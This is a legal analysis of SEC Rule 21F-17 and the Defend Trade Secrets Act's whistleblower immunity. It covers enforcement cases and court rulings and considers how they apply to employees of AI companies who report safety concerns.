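Some commentators have mocked the rule's use of the words "no person". Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, observed that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone. A column in the National Law Review argued that, read literally, it would prohibit an airline from delaying a whistleblower's flight to meet the SEC and would outlaw the secrecy of the confessional. Nobody expects the SEC to pursue such cases, but they show how much depends on "impede", which the rule does not define.

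The rule covers only communication with the SEC's staff. A clause that barred an engineer from writing to the NRC or a newspaper, but not to the SEC, would not break it. Under paragraph (b), if an employee of a company that has lawyers contacts the SEC first, the staff may talk to that employee without the consent of the company's lawyers. Without this provision, legal ethics rules might require the SEC's lawyers to go through the company's lawyers.

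The SEC's rule covers reports of a "possible" violation, so the employee does not have to be right. However, the possible violation must be of securities law, which mainly concerns honesty towards investors and fair trading. Unlike the NRC's rule, the SEC's rule does not cover reports of a danger that involves no violation.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the rule has one exception that lets companies enforce agreements about certain information related to the legal representation of a client. This broadly means privileged conversations between client and lawyer, and what a lawyer learns while acting for the client. A company can therefore usually hold its own lawyers to secrecy. The privilege protects conversations but not the facts discussed in them, so an engineer who told the company's lawyer about a failed test can still tell the SEC about the test.

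The rule has no exception for trade secrets. A company that threatened to enforce an NDA over a report to the SEC would break the rule even if the report contained the company's most valuable technical information.

### Permission and notice

The SEC's first case under Rule 21F-17, against KBR, concerned a form that barred witnesses in internal investigations from discussing their interviews without permission from the company's law department. The form was older than the rule, and company policy did not require investigators to use it. *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) found that the wording itself impeded reports because it threatened witnesses with discipline for talking without permission.

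KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings. It promised to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed the form since August 2011. It also added a savings clause that lets employees report possible violations of federal law to any government agency without getting permission or telling the company. The clause goes further than the rule requires, since an exemption that named only the SEC would apparently satisfy the text. Someone who wants to report to a different agency should check which agencies the savings clause in their own agreement covers.

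A requirement to notify the company also violates the rule, even if the company has no power to refuse. In 2023 the SEC acted against a clause that required former employees to tell the company about any agency request relating to a report or complaint, according to Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies*. On 9 September 2024 the SEC settled with seven listed companies. Two of them, AppFolio and TransUnion, had consulting agreements that required notice before consultants disclosed confidential information to a regulator. These two cases were the SEC's first about consultants.

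An AI company that requires researchers to get the legal department's approval before telling outsiders anything about its models is imposing the same kind of restriction as KBR's clause, in a different setting. The requirement needs an exemption for reports to the SEC.

### Giving up the award

Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, had 236 employees, according to Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company the SEC Is Not Your Problem*. Its separation agreements contained what looked like a standard savings clause, but from February 2020 to March 2023 they also required certain departing employees to waive any whistleblower award. The SEC (2023) found that this waiver removed an incentive meant to encourage people to come forward, and Monolith paid $225,000. An SEC official said that both private and public companies must avoid discouraging reports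 in this way.

All seven companies in the September 2024 group had used award waivers, and their savings clauses did not protect them either. Their penalties ranged from $19,500 to $1.3 million and totaled more than $3 million (Ceresney, June and Riewe, *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC’s Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments*). The SEC found that agreements at one of the seven, Acadia Healthcare, made employees give up either their right to complain to SEC staff or the money they might receive for doing so, according to the order as quoted in an enforcement database at NYU Law.

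The SEC stretches the word "impede" further when it applies it to award waivers than when it applies it to consent requirements. Someone who signs a waiver may still report to the SEC, and someone who reports out of conscience may not care about the money. The NRC's phrase "otherwise discourage" would fit a waiver better. But reporting can end a career, and many people would probably stay silent without the prospect of an award, which ranges from 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million.

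### Declaring that no complaint exists

Between 2011 and 2023, D. E. Shaw, an investment adviser that mainly runs hedge funds, made about 400 departing employees sign a release stating that they had not filed any complaint against the firm with any government agency. They had to sign to receive deferred pay and other benefits, which were sometimes worth millions of dollars.

An employee who had already gone to the SEC could either sign the declaration and lie, or refuse and lose the money, and a refusal would suggest to the firm that there was a complaint. Although the declaration concerned the past and did not forbid later reports, employees who knew about it could foresee this choice years before they left. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) found that the requirement raised impediments to whistleblowing. Davis Polk advises companies to drop such declarations or add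 a clear exception for protected reports.

### Savings clauses that are too narrow or too late

J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage and investment-advice business, used a release with a savings clause that named the SEC. From March 2020 to July 2023, it typically asked certain clients to sign the release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. At least 362 clients signed, for sums of up to about $165,000. The release required them to keep everything about the account confidential but allowed them to answer SEC inquiries.

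The SEC (2024) found that this exception was too narrow, because clients could reply to the SEC but could not contact it first. In some cases J.P. Morgan had reported the dispute to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but the SEC held that this did not mitigate the wording. The firm paid $18 million. The SEC's enforcement director said in *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) that the firm had made clients choose between receiving their money and reporting possible violations.

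Another common exception permits disclosures "required by law". D. E. Shaw's employment agreements and the consulting agreements of AppFolio and TransUnion included it. Whistleblowing is normally voluntary. No law requires a trader or a software engineer to send the SEC a tip, so the exception does not cover the tip.

D. E. Shaw also wrote a good savings clause but for years left it out of its employment agreement and release. In March 2017, after the SEC had brought a series of cases against other companies, the firm emailed all its employees to say that none of its agreements prohibited them from giving regulators information, including documents, and that they did not have to tell the firm if they did. It put similar wording in its handbook and policies. But it did not change its standard employment agreement until April 2019, or its release until the summer of 2023, when the SEC was already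 investigating.

An employee who left in 2020 had therefore received an accurate email three years earlier, but had to sign a document that suggested the opposite to get paid. The SEC treated the uncorrected documents as violations, and the firm paid $10 million. Calitri writes in *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* that this was more than twenty times the previous record penalty for breaking the rule.

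To pass all these tests, a savings clause must let the employee contact the agency first, without permission or notice, hand over confidential documents, and keep any award. It must also appear in every document the employee signs.

### Why the SEC does not need a silenced witness

In the KBR order and all seven orders of September 2024, the SEC wrote that it knew of no one the clause had kept from reporting, and of no attempt by the company to enforce it. In the D. E. Shaw case, however, the SEC knew of one former employee whom the agreements had initially discouraged from reporting.

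After KBR settled, WilmerHale objected to this approach in *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement*. The law firm argued that an "action to impede" must have the purpose of impeding, and the SEC had not found that KBR had that purpose. It also noted that the rule's examples are enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, which suggests that merely having a general one is allowed. Finally, it thought the SEC had misread the form. Companies have good reasons to ask witnesses not to discuss an interview, such as protecting legal privilege and keeping witnesses from influencing each other's memories, and no evidence showed that any employee had understood the form to cover reports to the government.

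The argument about purpose has some force. "Action to impede" can mean an action taken in order to impede, and WilmerHale pointed out that the SEC had written of "efforts to impede" when it adopted the rule. But that phrase also helps the SEC, because an effort to impede can fail. So even if the rule requires a bad purpose, the SEC would not necessarily have to find someone who stayed silent.

The argument from the rule's examples is weaker, because the word "including" introduces them and so other actions can also count. Giving an employee a form that threatens dismissal, as KBR's did, is plainly an action. A promise of confidentiality with no stated penalty, like the one in D. E. Shaw's employment agreements, is a harder case under the text.

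Requiring a victim would also make the rule harder to enforce. People who obey a gag clause do not complain to the SEC about it, so the agency would have the most trouble proving harm where a clause was most effective. The NRC avoided this problem by forbidding the provision itself. None of the companies in these cases challenged the SEC's reading of the rule before a judge.

### Did Congress give the SEC this power?

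Another objection is that the SEC had no authority to make the rule. Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act, which Dodd-Frank added, expressly prohibits only retaliation by employers. The column in the National Law Review pointed out that the section does not directly prohibit anyone from impeding a report, and that it lets the SEC make only such rules as are necessary or appropriate. On this view, because Congress chose to ban only retaliation by employers, the SEC may not also ban everyone from impeding reports.

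A federal court in New York considered this in a case against Collector's Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia that the SEC accused of defrauding investors. According to Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*, some investors had signed a settlement with the company. Their lawyer told the SEC that a confidentiality agreement kept them from talking to its staff voluntarily. The investors later responded to a subpoena, and the company and its chief executive sued them for breach of contract after finding out.

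The defendants argued that the rule applies to any person, while Section 21F deals only with employees. In *Report and Recommendation*, Magistrate Judge Gorenstein (2021) advised against dismissing the case, and the district court agreed in July 2021. National Law Review's *Still More Whether SEC Exceeded Its Authority Adopting Rule 21F-17* explains that the court relied on the statute's definition of a whistleblower, which is not limited to employees. The court also rejected a free speech argument, as it recorded in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*. Proskauer's *SDNY Confidentiality Agreement Impeded Investors from Whistleblowing* describes a later ruling in the same case that the agreement had impeded the investors.

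The definition shows whom Congress wanted to protect, but it does not fully explain why the SEC may regulate contracts. A better reply to the objection is that the award programme would not work if companies could make people sign away their ability to use it, so a rule against such contracts seems "appropriate" to carrying out the statute. That argument is strongest for award waivers, because Congress created the awards. Yet these waivers fit the rule's wording least well, since the rule is about communicating and does not mention money. A company fighting an award-waiver case would probably do better to dispute the meaning of "impede" than the SEC's authority.

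The ruling came from one trial court and does not bind others. It also concerned defendants who had sued people for talking, which the rule's text expressly covers. The Supreme Court later held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to an agency's reading, though words like "appropriate" can give an agency some discretion. The rule's core therefore looks fairly safe, but the SEC can rely less than before on its own interpretation where the rule's application is less clear.

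### What an employee can do with the rule

An employee who finds a forbidden clause in a contract probably cannot sue over it. Neither the rule nor Section 21F expressly allows such a lawsuit, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that a regulation cannot create a right to sue that Congress did not. The penalties go to the government, as they do under the NRC's rule.

Section 21F lets whistleblowers sue for retaliation, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that they must have reported to the SEC before the employer punished them. An employee fired after complaining only to a manager has no claim under that section.

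The rule is more useful as a defence. The court in *Erhart* relied on it in refusing to enforce a bank's secrecy agreement against reports to the SEC. An employee could also cite section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act, which voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the act or the SEC's rules. Because breaking the rule violates securities law, employees can also report the clause itself to the SEC, as whistleblowers did with OpenAI's agreements in 2024.

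### Enforcement under Chairman Atkins

Paul Atkins became chairman of the SEC in April 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes sweeping changes that year in leadership, priorities and personnel, which left the agency with a smaller workforce and three commissioners, all from the president's party. The firm's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) sums up the new approach as "quality over quantity".

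For more than a year under Atkins, the SEC brought no case under Rule 21F-17, until it settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker for $148,000 on 22 May 2026. Between 2020 and 2024, about 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, had signed separation agreements to get severance pay. The agreements allowed them to file charges with the SEC but made them waive any award. The SEC again wrote, in *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), that it knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the clause and of no attempt to enforce it. Foot Locker had begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it but had missed some of its templates.

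Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) presents the case as a sign of clear continuity. The law firm Pillsbury found it notable that the SEC acted even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors. The case shows that the new commissioners accept the theory behind KBR that wording alone can break the rule. They also accept its extension to waivers of whistleblower awards. But one case in thirteen months is weak evidence that enforcing the rule is a priority, since the previous leadership announced seven in one day.

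The penalty was also small, at about $1,000 per agreement according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The same calculation gives $25,000 per release for D. E. Shaw and nearly $50,000 per client for J.P. Morgan. The violations differed, and Foot Locker had cooperated, but $1,000 per agreement would do little by itself to deter a large AI company.

The award programme remains active. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*, counted fourteen award orders between 22 and 30 September 2026, the largest such round to date. A person who signs a waiver of awards therefore still gives up a real chance of being paid.

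News about the SEC's "gag rule" refers to a policy in Rule 202.5(e), which required people and companies that settled with the SEC to promise not to deny its allegations in public. The SEC rescinded that policy in May 2026, after more than fifty years. The rescission did not change Rule 21F-17, which protects people who want to talk to the SEC. Both rules affected the Foot Locker order, in which the company settled "without admitting the findings" instead of using the older wording, "without admitting or denying", that KBR had used.

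### When a safety concern is a securities matter

A safety concern about an AI model becomes a securities matter mainly when the company has misled investors about it. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements about material facts in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

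Suppose a company tells investors that before each release it tests whether the model can help people make biological weapons, and a researcher knows that the company skipped the tests for one model. The researcher has evidence of a possible securities violation, and Rule 21F-17 protects reporting it to the SEC. If the company had told investors nothing about its testing, or had admitted that it sometimes skips tests, the release might be just as dangerous, but the researcher would have much less to tell the SEC, and the company could argue that its NDA still applied.

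This also applies to companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange, because their shares are securities and a funding round is a sale. In a case that Morrison Foerster describes, the SEC sued Nathan Fuller in May 2026 for raising about $12.3 million from roughly 150 investors with claims about trading bots that used AI. According to the SEC, he put only about 3 percent of the money into crypto assets and used no bots. The same law would cover lies about a safety test if they mattered to investors.

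Materiality is often hard to show. On 21 May 2026, a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the SEC's case against two fund managers who had not told investors about interest-free loans they had taken from the fund. The court found the omission immaterial because the investors already knew about the fund's cash problems. An AI company could similarly argue that everybody knows its models sometimes misbehave. Courts also tend to dismiss vague assurances, such as a claim to take safety seriously, as promotional talk that no investor would rely on. An employee's report is much stronger if it concerns a specific statement about a test, a safeguard or an incident.

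These difficulties matter more to a court deciding a fraud case than to an employee deciding whether to report, because Rule 21F-17 requires only a "possible" violation. But an employee who can't point to a statement to investors cannot count on the rule.

### What changes when an AI company lists its shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Rule 21F-17 already restricted its agreements before then, as the Monolith case shows. Listing mainly changes how much the company must tell investors and how the law protects employees who object internally.

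To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement describing its business and risks. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving intent to deceive. The company must then file annual and quarterly reports. Any of these filings may contain statements about safety that an employee knows are wrong, so after a company goes public, more safety concerns are likely to be securities matters as well.

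A company that warns investors in detail that its models may escape control or help criminals has not hidden those risks. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility, as a federal appeals court held in *In re Alphabet* (2021), a case about a software flaw that had exposed users' data at Google. An AI company could face the same accusation if it warned that it might lose control of its agents without disclosing that a serious incident had already occurred.

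The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies. It forbids retaliation against those who report, to a supervisor or to the government, what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules. This fills much of the gap that *Digital Realty* left. An Anthropic researcher who told a manager that a safety claim in a filing was false would now have a federal remedy if the company retaliated, even without having contacted the SEC. A researcher at a private AI company who said the same about a presentation to investors would generally have to report to the SEC first for federal securities law to protect them.

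## The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity and its limits

An employee who reports to the NRC or the SEC may still be sued for trade secret theft, because neither agency's rule expressly frees the employee from liability. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 made these lawsuits easier to bring by giving owners of trade secrets a general right to sue in federal court, where before they had relied mainly on state law. Section 7 of the act also provides the immunity for confidential reports.

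The immunity follows a proposal by Peter Menell, a Berkeley law professor. A draft of his article reached congressional staff working on the bill, and Menell (2017) writes in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* that section 7 implements his proposal.

### Menell's argument

Menell described the legal risks whistleblowers faced in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), four months before the act became law. A growing number of companies were suing whistleblowers and their lawyers over NDAs. Courts recognised a limited privilege to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, but it depended on the nature of the information, how the person had obtained it and the purpose of the disclosure. Most employees did not know about the privilege, and those who did would need a lawyer to assess whether it applied. Showing the lawyer the documents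 could itself lead to a lawsuit.

Menell's solution relies on the fact that a trade secret has value only while competitors don't know it. An official who reads about a secret process and keeps quiet does the owner no commercial harm. Federal law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets without authorisation, and lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality. Menell concluded that the law could let employees speak freely to officials and lawyers without weakening protection for legitimate secrets, and that courts would no longer have to weigh the interests in each case.

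Company lawyers have been less comfortable with the immunity. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* warns that a whistleblower could reveal valuable secrets while exposing the company to penalties, and that the company "would have no recourse". The company does lack recourse for the report itself, but the immunity does not cover a competitor who later obtains the secret or an employee who also sells it.

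### What the immunity requires

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Exceptions to prohibitions*, gives the immunity to "an individual", so a company or campaign group that passes on a secret cannot rely on it. The individual need not be an employee. A contractor qualifies, and so does a lawyer who forwards a client's documents to an agency.

The immunity removes criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law, but only for disclosing a secret. It does not cover acquiring a secret by improper means or using it without permission, which trade secret law also forbids.

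The disclosure must go to a federal, state or local government official or to an attorney. It can reach the official indirectly, for instance through the employee's lawyer. The statute does not list journalists or foreign regulators. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the 2016 act replaced an older exception that applied only if the government body had lawful authority over the suspected violation. The current text lacks that condition, so an engineer who sends evidence to the wrong agency should still have immunity.

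The disclosure must also be "in confidence", a phrase Congress did not define. Allen Matkins (2016), a California law firm, asked whether it is enough for the employee to tell only the official, or whether the official must also promise to keep the secret. The first reading is easier to apply, because an employee can control who receives the documents but not what an agency does with them. A cautious employee would still mark the documents confidential and ask the agency to treat them that way.

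The employee must make the disclosure "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The suspicion can be wrong, and the law can be civil or criminal. The law firm Allen Matkins pointed out that the suspected violator does not have to be the owner of the secret, and it thought the reporting condition imposed no practical limit because somebody might be breaking any of thousands of laws. That may be right for an established industry with detailed regulations, but in a new field, a product can be dangerous before any legislature has regulated the danger. An engineer who discloses a secret design because it is unsafe, but cannot connect the danger to any law, has no immunity. The NRC's rule would still protect an engineer who reported such a danger at a nuclear plant.

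A separate provision lets anyone include a trade secret in a complaint or other court document filed under seal, so that the public cannot read it. This provision does not contain the word "solely". An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case, if every document containing it is filed under seal and the employee otherwise reveals it only under a court order.

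### How well agencies keep secrets

Menell's premise is strongest for federal officials. The Trade Secrets Act, a much older criminal statute (18 U.S.C. 1905), forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets and other confidential business information they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders must lose their jobs and can face up to a year in prison. Companies cannot sue under this statute, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing a document unlawfully.

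The exception for authorised disclosures matters because Congress and the agencies have sometimes decided that the public should see certain trade secrets. The Clean Air Act, for example, does not let companies keep their emissions data confidential, even if the data would otherwise be a trade secret, so an official who publishes it breaks no duty.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In many cases, courts used to require proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a newspaper's request for data on how much each store received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its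 owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The ruling gave Menell's premise more support than it had when he wrote.

The exemption applies less clearly to whistleblowers' documents, because the company did not hand over the information and received no assurance of confidentiality from the agency. The exemption lists trade secrets separately, so a true trade secret should be protected even without that assurance, and other exemptions protect investigations and confidential sources. But a 1987 executive order tells agencies to warn the "submitter" before releasing business information, and it defines the submitter as whoever provided the information. In these cases that is the whistleblower, so the company may hear about a planned release too late to object.

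The NRC's procedure for proprietary information, 10 CFR 2.390, has a similar gap. Before the rewrite required by the 2025 executive order, a company that wanted the NRC to withhold a document had to mark it and supply a sworn statement explaining, among other things, whether the owner had kept the information confidential and how its release would harm the owner's competitive position. A whistleblower can mark a document but usually cannot swear to the owner's commercial interests. The NRC's 1990 advice that employees tell its staff when information may be proprietary partly solves this problem.

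Even if a company proved its case, the NRC could weigh the harm from disclosure against the public's right to understand the basis and effects of a proposed decision. It could therefore publish a real commercial secret that was important enough to a licensing decision. Menell's mechanism works well for secrets that have no bearing on a public decision, but a regulator may have reason to publish a fact that bears directly on safety.

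The federal Trade Secrets Act does not cover state and local officials, whose duty to keep information confidential depends on state law. Allen Matkins gave the example of California's whistleblower hotline, where that duty applied only during the initial review of a call.

A lawyer owes confidentiality to the client, here the whistleblower, who can release the lawyer from that duty. The company's main protection is therefore trade secret law itself, which binds the lawyer too. Legal duties also do not stop hackers. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that intruders had broken into its electronic filing system the year before and might have traded on what they found. No channel is perfectly secure, but the premise is still sound enough to justify the immunity, since a company faces much the same risks when it sends its own secrets to an agency.

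### The duty to give notice

Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. They can do so by referring to a policy document about reporting suspected violations. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016.

An employer that leaves out the notice cannot recover attorney's fees or exemplary damages if it later sues that employee under the federal act, though it pays no fine. Exemplary damages are an additional award for wilful and malicious theft and can reach twice the ordinary damages. In *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017), a federal court in Michigan held that companies could not recover attorney's fees or exemplary damages because they had given no notice, according to IPWatchdog.

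This is a weak incentive, because the employer can still obtain ordinary damages and an injunction (an order to stop using or revealing the secret). The penalty also matters only in a lawsuit that the employer wins, so the employer loses nothing if an employee stays silent because the contract never mentioned the immunity. Under the NRC's and SEC's rules, by contrast, the wording of such a contract could itself lead to a penalty. Giving the notice is also not enough to satisfy the SEC, since a contract can describe the trade secret immunity accurately and still require employees to waive their whistleblower awards.

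### Proving the immunity in court

The first reported case on the immunity worried Menell. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum, spoke to its in-house lawyers in September 2016 during an investigation of how it handled claims. Later that week he removed boxes of documents and a laptop from the office after business hours. He returned the laptop but not the documents, which he had given to his lawyer. The lawyer told Unum that they might be evidence for government inquiries into its business practices. Unum sued for trade secret theft and for conversion, which means wrongfully taking or keeping someone else's property.

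In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's lawsuit against Loftus. Loftus had not filed a whistleblower lawsuit, and the judge could not tell from Unum's complaint what he had taken, whether all of it had gone to his lawyer, or what else he might do with it. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court, destroy their copies and disclose whether anyone else had received them. Loftus could not give the documents to any third party without the court's permission.

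Menell objected in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the judge had treated the immunity as an ordinary defence. He compared the Act's immunity with that of police officers, which the Supreme Court in *Saucier v. Katz* (2001) described as protection from the lawsuit itself. In his view, an employee should only have to swear that the documents went to a lawyer or an official for a permitted purpose. The company would then need concrete evidence to the contrary for the case to continue.

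Courts have not adopted this approach. They regularly hold that the immunity is an affirmative defence, which the employee must prove, according to WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024). The Act's wording gives them some support, because "be held" liable describes the result of a lawsuit, not freedom from being sued. But a judge can decide an affirmative defence early. Police officers, for example, must also plead their immunity, and judges are supposed to rule on it as soon as possible. A court could do the same here by first limiting the evidence to where the documents went.

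Menell's criticism of the order against Loftus is harder to answer. The order banned giving the documents to third parties, which appears to include the government, so it restricted the reports that Congress had just protected. According to PacerMonitor, the case closed in February 2017, less than three months after the ruling.

The immunity did protect an employee in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018). Wendy Christian sued Lannett for sex and disability discrimination after it dismissed her. She had kept company documents, and during the lawsuit she gave her lawyers more than 22,000 pages, which they produced under a court order. Lannett then brought a trade secret claim against her. The federal court in eastern Pennsylvania threw out the claim because the immunity covered her disclosure to her lawyers. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* notes that the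 court therefore treated an ordinary discrimination claim as a suspected violation of law.

The two rulings are consistent, as JD Supra explains. Christian's discrimination case was already before the judge, who could see why her lawyers needed the documents. In Loftus, the judge had only Unum's version of events. Christian's case was also easy to decide in one respect, because Lannett was complaining about documents that a court had ordered her to produce.

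Christopher Young, the defendant in *Argos v. Young* (2019), worked for Argos, a concrete company, and in 2013 he filed a whistleblower lawsuit alleging that it fixed prices. State and federal authorities investigated but declined to take over the case, and his lawyer dropped it in 2016. Argos dismissed him at about that time, and he joined a competitor. Two years later Argos sued him for stealing trade secrets. Young replied that he had copied the documents for his lawyer, but the federal court in northern Georgia let the claim continue because Argos alleged that much of what he took had nothing to do with price fixing.

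Argos had some reason for suspicion, since Young was working for a rival. Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020) considered the ruling sound on the record but warned that the immunity no longer spares anyone a lawsuit if an employer can get past it merely by alleging that some documents were irrelevant. The update also said the long delay suggested retaliation. In January 2021 Argos admitted to the Department of Justice that it had conspired to fix prices and rig bids for concrete, and it agreed to pay about $20 million. Young had been right about the violation, but that had not been enough to get the case against him dismissed at the start.

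Based on the early cases, IPWatchdog advised companies to sue first, because their complaint then sets the facts that a judge can consider at the start. Michael Pircio avoided this problem because of a letter from his lawyer. Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy with compliance. In July 2020, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a bribery scandal that involved a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. According to the companies, Pircio downloaded 57 confidential FirstEnergy files after Clearsulting had fired him. His lawyer passed files to the SEC. When Clearsulting demanded that Pircio delete the files, the lawyer replied in the letter that they had gone only to counsel and, through counsel, to government officials.

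The companies attached that letter to their complaint. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), a federal judge in the Northern District of Ohio dismissed both trade secret claims because the companies' own filings established the immunity. He called this an unusual circumstance, and a more careful employer could leave the letter out. Courts have mostly declined to apply the immunity this early in a case. In *Thermo Fisher v. Arthur* (2023), which WilmerHale cites, a Missouri federal court refused immunity to a man who had kept thousands of documents when arguably only a fraction concerned the alleged violations.

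Even an employee who would win may therefore have to pay for a year of litigation. The act allows the employee to recover attorney's fees if the employer brought the claim in bad faith, but bad faith is difficult to prove. An early decision on immunity is even harder to get in a criminal case. WilmerHale notes that, before any charge, the prosecutor alone decides whether to recognize the immunity.

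### Mixed motives and award money

Few people report their employer for one reason alone. They may be angry about a dismissal or want a better settlement, and some hope for a whistleblower award, which can be large. In January 2026, the health company Kaiser settled government claims for $556 million plus interest, with $95 million to go to the whistleblowers (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). An employer could argue that someone who wants such an award does not disclose a secret "solely" to report a violation.

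The better reading distinguishes the purpose of the disclosure from the employee's reasons for reporting. A person who sends a document to the SEC in the hope of an award is using the document only to report, because the report is how one earns the award. Congress had created the SEC's awards six years before it passed the immunity, and Menell had praised them in his proposal. Congress probably did not mean to deny the immunity to everyone who responded to an incentive it had created.

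*FirstEnergy* supports this reading. The companies suggested that Pircio's motives were not entirely pure, but the judge held that this made no difference when they had not alleged that he showed the files to anyone outside the permitted channels. This is one trial court's ruling, and the judge did not discuss awards.

"Solely" still excludes some conduct from the immunity. An employee who threatens to send secrets to a regulator unless the company pays more severance is using them to bargain. As the Ohio court described *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), the immunity protected disclosures of suspected health care fraud to a lawyer and the Department of Justice, but not the alleged use of the same secrets to attract patients and encourage malpractice lawsuits.

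### Taking documents to support a report

Documents make a report much more persuasive, but the immunity refers only to disclosure. Except as it expressly provides, the statute does not limit liability for otherwise unlawful acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". FirstEnergy and Clearsulting therefore argued that Pircio was liable for acquiring the files, even if he could lawfully give them to his lawyer.

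The judge disagreed. He thought it would be nonsensical to protect disclosing a secret to the government but not acquiring it for that purpose. He also found that exceeding one's permission to view files was not one of the statute's "improper means", which include such things as theft, bribery and espionage. This result is sensible, but the second reason depended partly on the companies not alleging theft in their complaint, and another employer could allege it.

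The claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, failed because Pircio had not broken into anything. Three months later, the Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). An employee who misuses files he is allowed to open generally does not violate it, though someone who uses a colleague's password might. Conversion also remains a risk, and the court in *Unum* thought the company would probably win on that claim.

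The leading case on how much an employee may take predates the immunity and concerns a contract. Mary Cafasso worked for General Dynamics C4 Systems, a defence contractor. After learning that she would lose her job, she copied nearly eleven gigabytes of data, tens of thousands of pages, for a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. The Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the proceeds. She chose the files by folder and file name, without opening them. They included privileged legal messages, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application that the Patent Office had ordered kept secret.

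In *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), Cafasso admitted breaking her confidentiality agreement but argued that public policy should excuse her. The Ninth Circuit saw "some merit" in such an exception but did not decide whether to adopt it. Even if it existed, she would have had to show why removing the documents was reasonably necessary for her claim, and she could not do that for a collection she had not read. The court also upheld an order that she pay the company's legal fees on the contract claim. It accepted that fee awards might discourage other whistleblowers but did not think this excused misconduct.

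The trial judge in the same case had gone further. According to the National Law Review's *In Ninth Circuit, Whistleblowers Not Exempt From Confidentiality Agreements* (2011), the judge held that encouraging people to investigate fraud does not create a public policy in favour of breaking confidentiality agreements. The appeals court did not adopt that broader position, so lower courts remained free to protect a more careful employee.

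One of them did so in a False Claims Act case against Masimo, a medical device company. The whistleblowers had taken only documents relevant to the alleged fraud, and the court held that this was not wrongful despite their NDAs. The court wrote that the Ninth Circuit had endorsed an exemption for whistleblowers (quoted in Federal Bar Association, 2016). That overstates *Cafasso*, but *Cafasso* did distinguish selective from indiscriminate taking, and the court in *Erhart* later drew the same distinction.

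State law can address different questions. In 2016, Massachusetts's highest court adopted a seven-factor test in the case of a lawyer who had taken documents from her firm to support a discrimination complaint. Fisher Phillips describes the test as looking at the totality of the circumstances, including how the employee came across the documents and what she did with them. The test determines whether the employer may punish the employee for taking the documents, so it does not settle whether she owes damages under a contract.

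Menell believed that Congress had freed employees from proving that every document was relevant, since people without legal training often cannot tell. In practice, courts have still considered relevance when applying the word "solely", as in *Argos* and *Thermo Fisher*. An employee is much safer copying only a few documents that clearly relate to the suspected violation, and can describe the rest so that the agency can demand them from the company.

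### Whether the immunity reaches contract claims

Courts could read the immunity in either of two ways when a company sues over an NDA instead.

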